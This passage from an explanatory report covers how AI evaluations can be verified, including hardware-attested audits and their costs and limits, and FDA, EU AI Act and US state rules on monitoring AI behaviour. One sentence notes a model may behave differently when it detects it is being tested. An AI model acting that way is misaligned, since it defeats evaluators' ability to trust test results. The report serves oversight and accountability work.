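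Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with hardware attestation. The test runs inside an isolated program, which starts from public code and creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement that identifies both. The model's maker and the auditor check the statement. The maker then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions, so neither has to show its material to the other. The isolated program decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single score. The hardware signs a statement

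$$A_{M,\,C,\,D \,\to\, R},$$

which binds the hashes of the model $M$, test code $C$ and test data $D$ to the result $R$. A public log stores the statement. The same kind of hardware can later serve the model to users and attach a signed statement to each answer, linking it to the tested model and its score.

The prototype tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's introduction instead gives the overhead as 21.7 times, which matches its figures for an unprotected CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that can isolate programs.

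The 4-bit model in the isolated program scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, which could also process longer inputs. The hardware can prove that the 4-bit model came from the original weights, but this does not make the 4-bit score valid for the original. The 4-bit model also scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two other machine setups. The scores differed mainly because the model sampled its answers at random, and a signed score from one run doesn't show this variation.

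The user also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, here Amazon. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by letting a company prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran a computation correctly. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower.

Neither method shows whether the test is good. The questions may be too easy, the model may have seen them in training, or it may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The furniture shop could get an attested score on English questions and still not know how well the model serves its French customers. Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from judging their quality. The auditor can publish the questions later so that anyone can evaluate them and check that they match the recorded hash.

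### What regulators ask for

The most specific demands for evidence of behavior come from US medical-device regulation. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future changes to an AI device authorized in advance. A plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

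The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original, because comparing it only with the previous version could hide a slow decline. For example, five small losses of one percentage point in accuracy would add up to five points. If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not make the change.

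The guidance also ties results to specific versions. A new version of a device generally needs a new identifier. The labeling should describe any changes specific to one site, which would help a hospital that uses a locally tuned model. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), update procedures should state what triggers monitoring, how often it happens and how to return to an earlier version. They should also cover changes in performance for particular groups of patients.

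Most of this is only recommended, since FDA says "should" in its guidance does not mean "required". But a manufacturer can use a plan only if the agency authorizes it, and the agency may require performance criteria. For AI devices more broadly, Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes draft guidance on plans for detecting changes in performance and their possible causes, such as shifts in input data.

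The EU's AI Act also requires evidence of behavior, but most of the relevant rules don't apply yet. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must have a written monitoring plan and must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the monitoring requirement.

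However, the EU has postponed the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check systems against. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also postpones most of the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect before those dates. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

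The amendment also removes the mandatory template for monitoring plans, and the European Commission will publish voluntary guidance by September 2, 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties. They can comply by following a voluntary code that commits them to evaluating their models and monitoring them after release.

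US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general models) rely more on documents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The frameworks describe what developers intend to do, and incident reports provide evidence of how a system behaved only after someone has noticed a failure.
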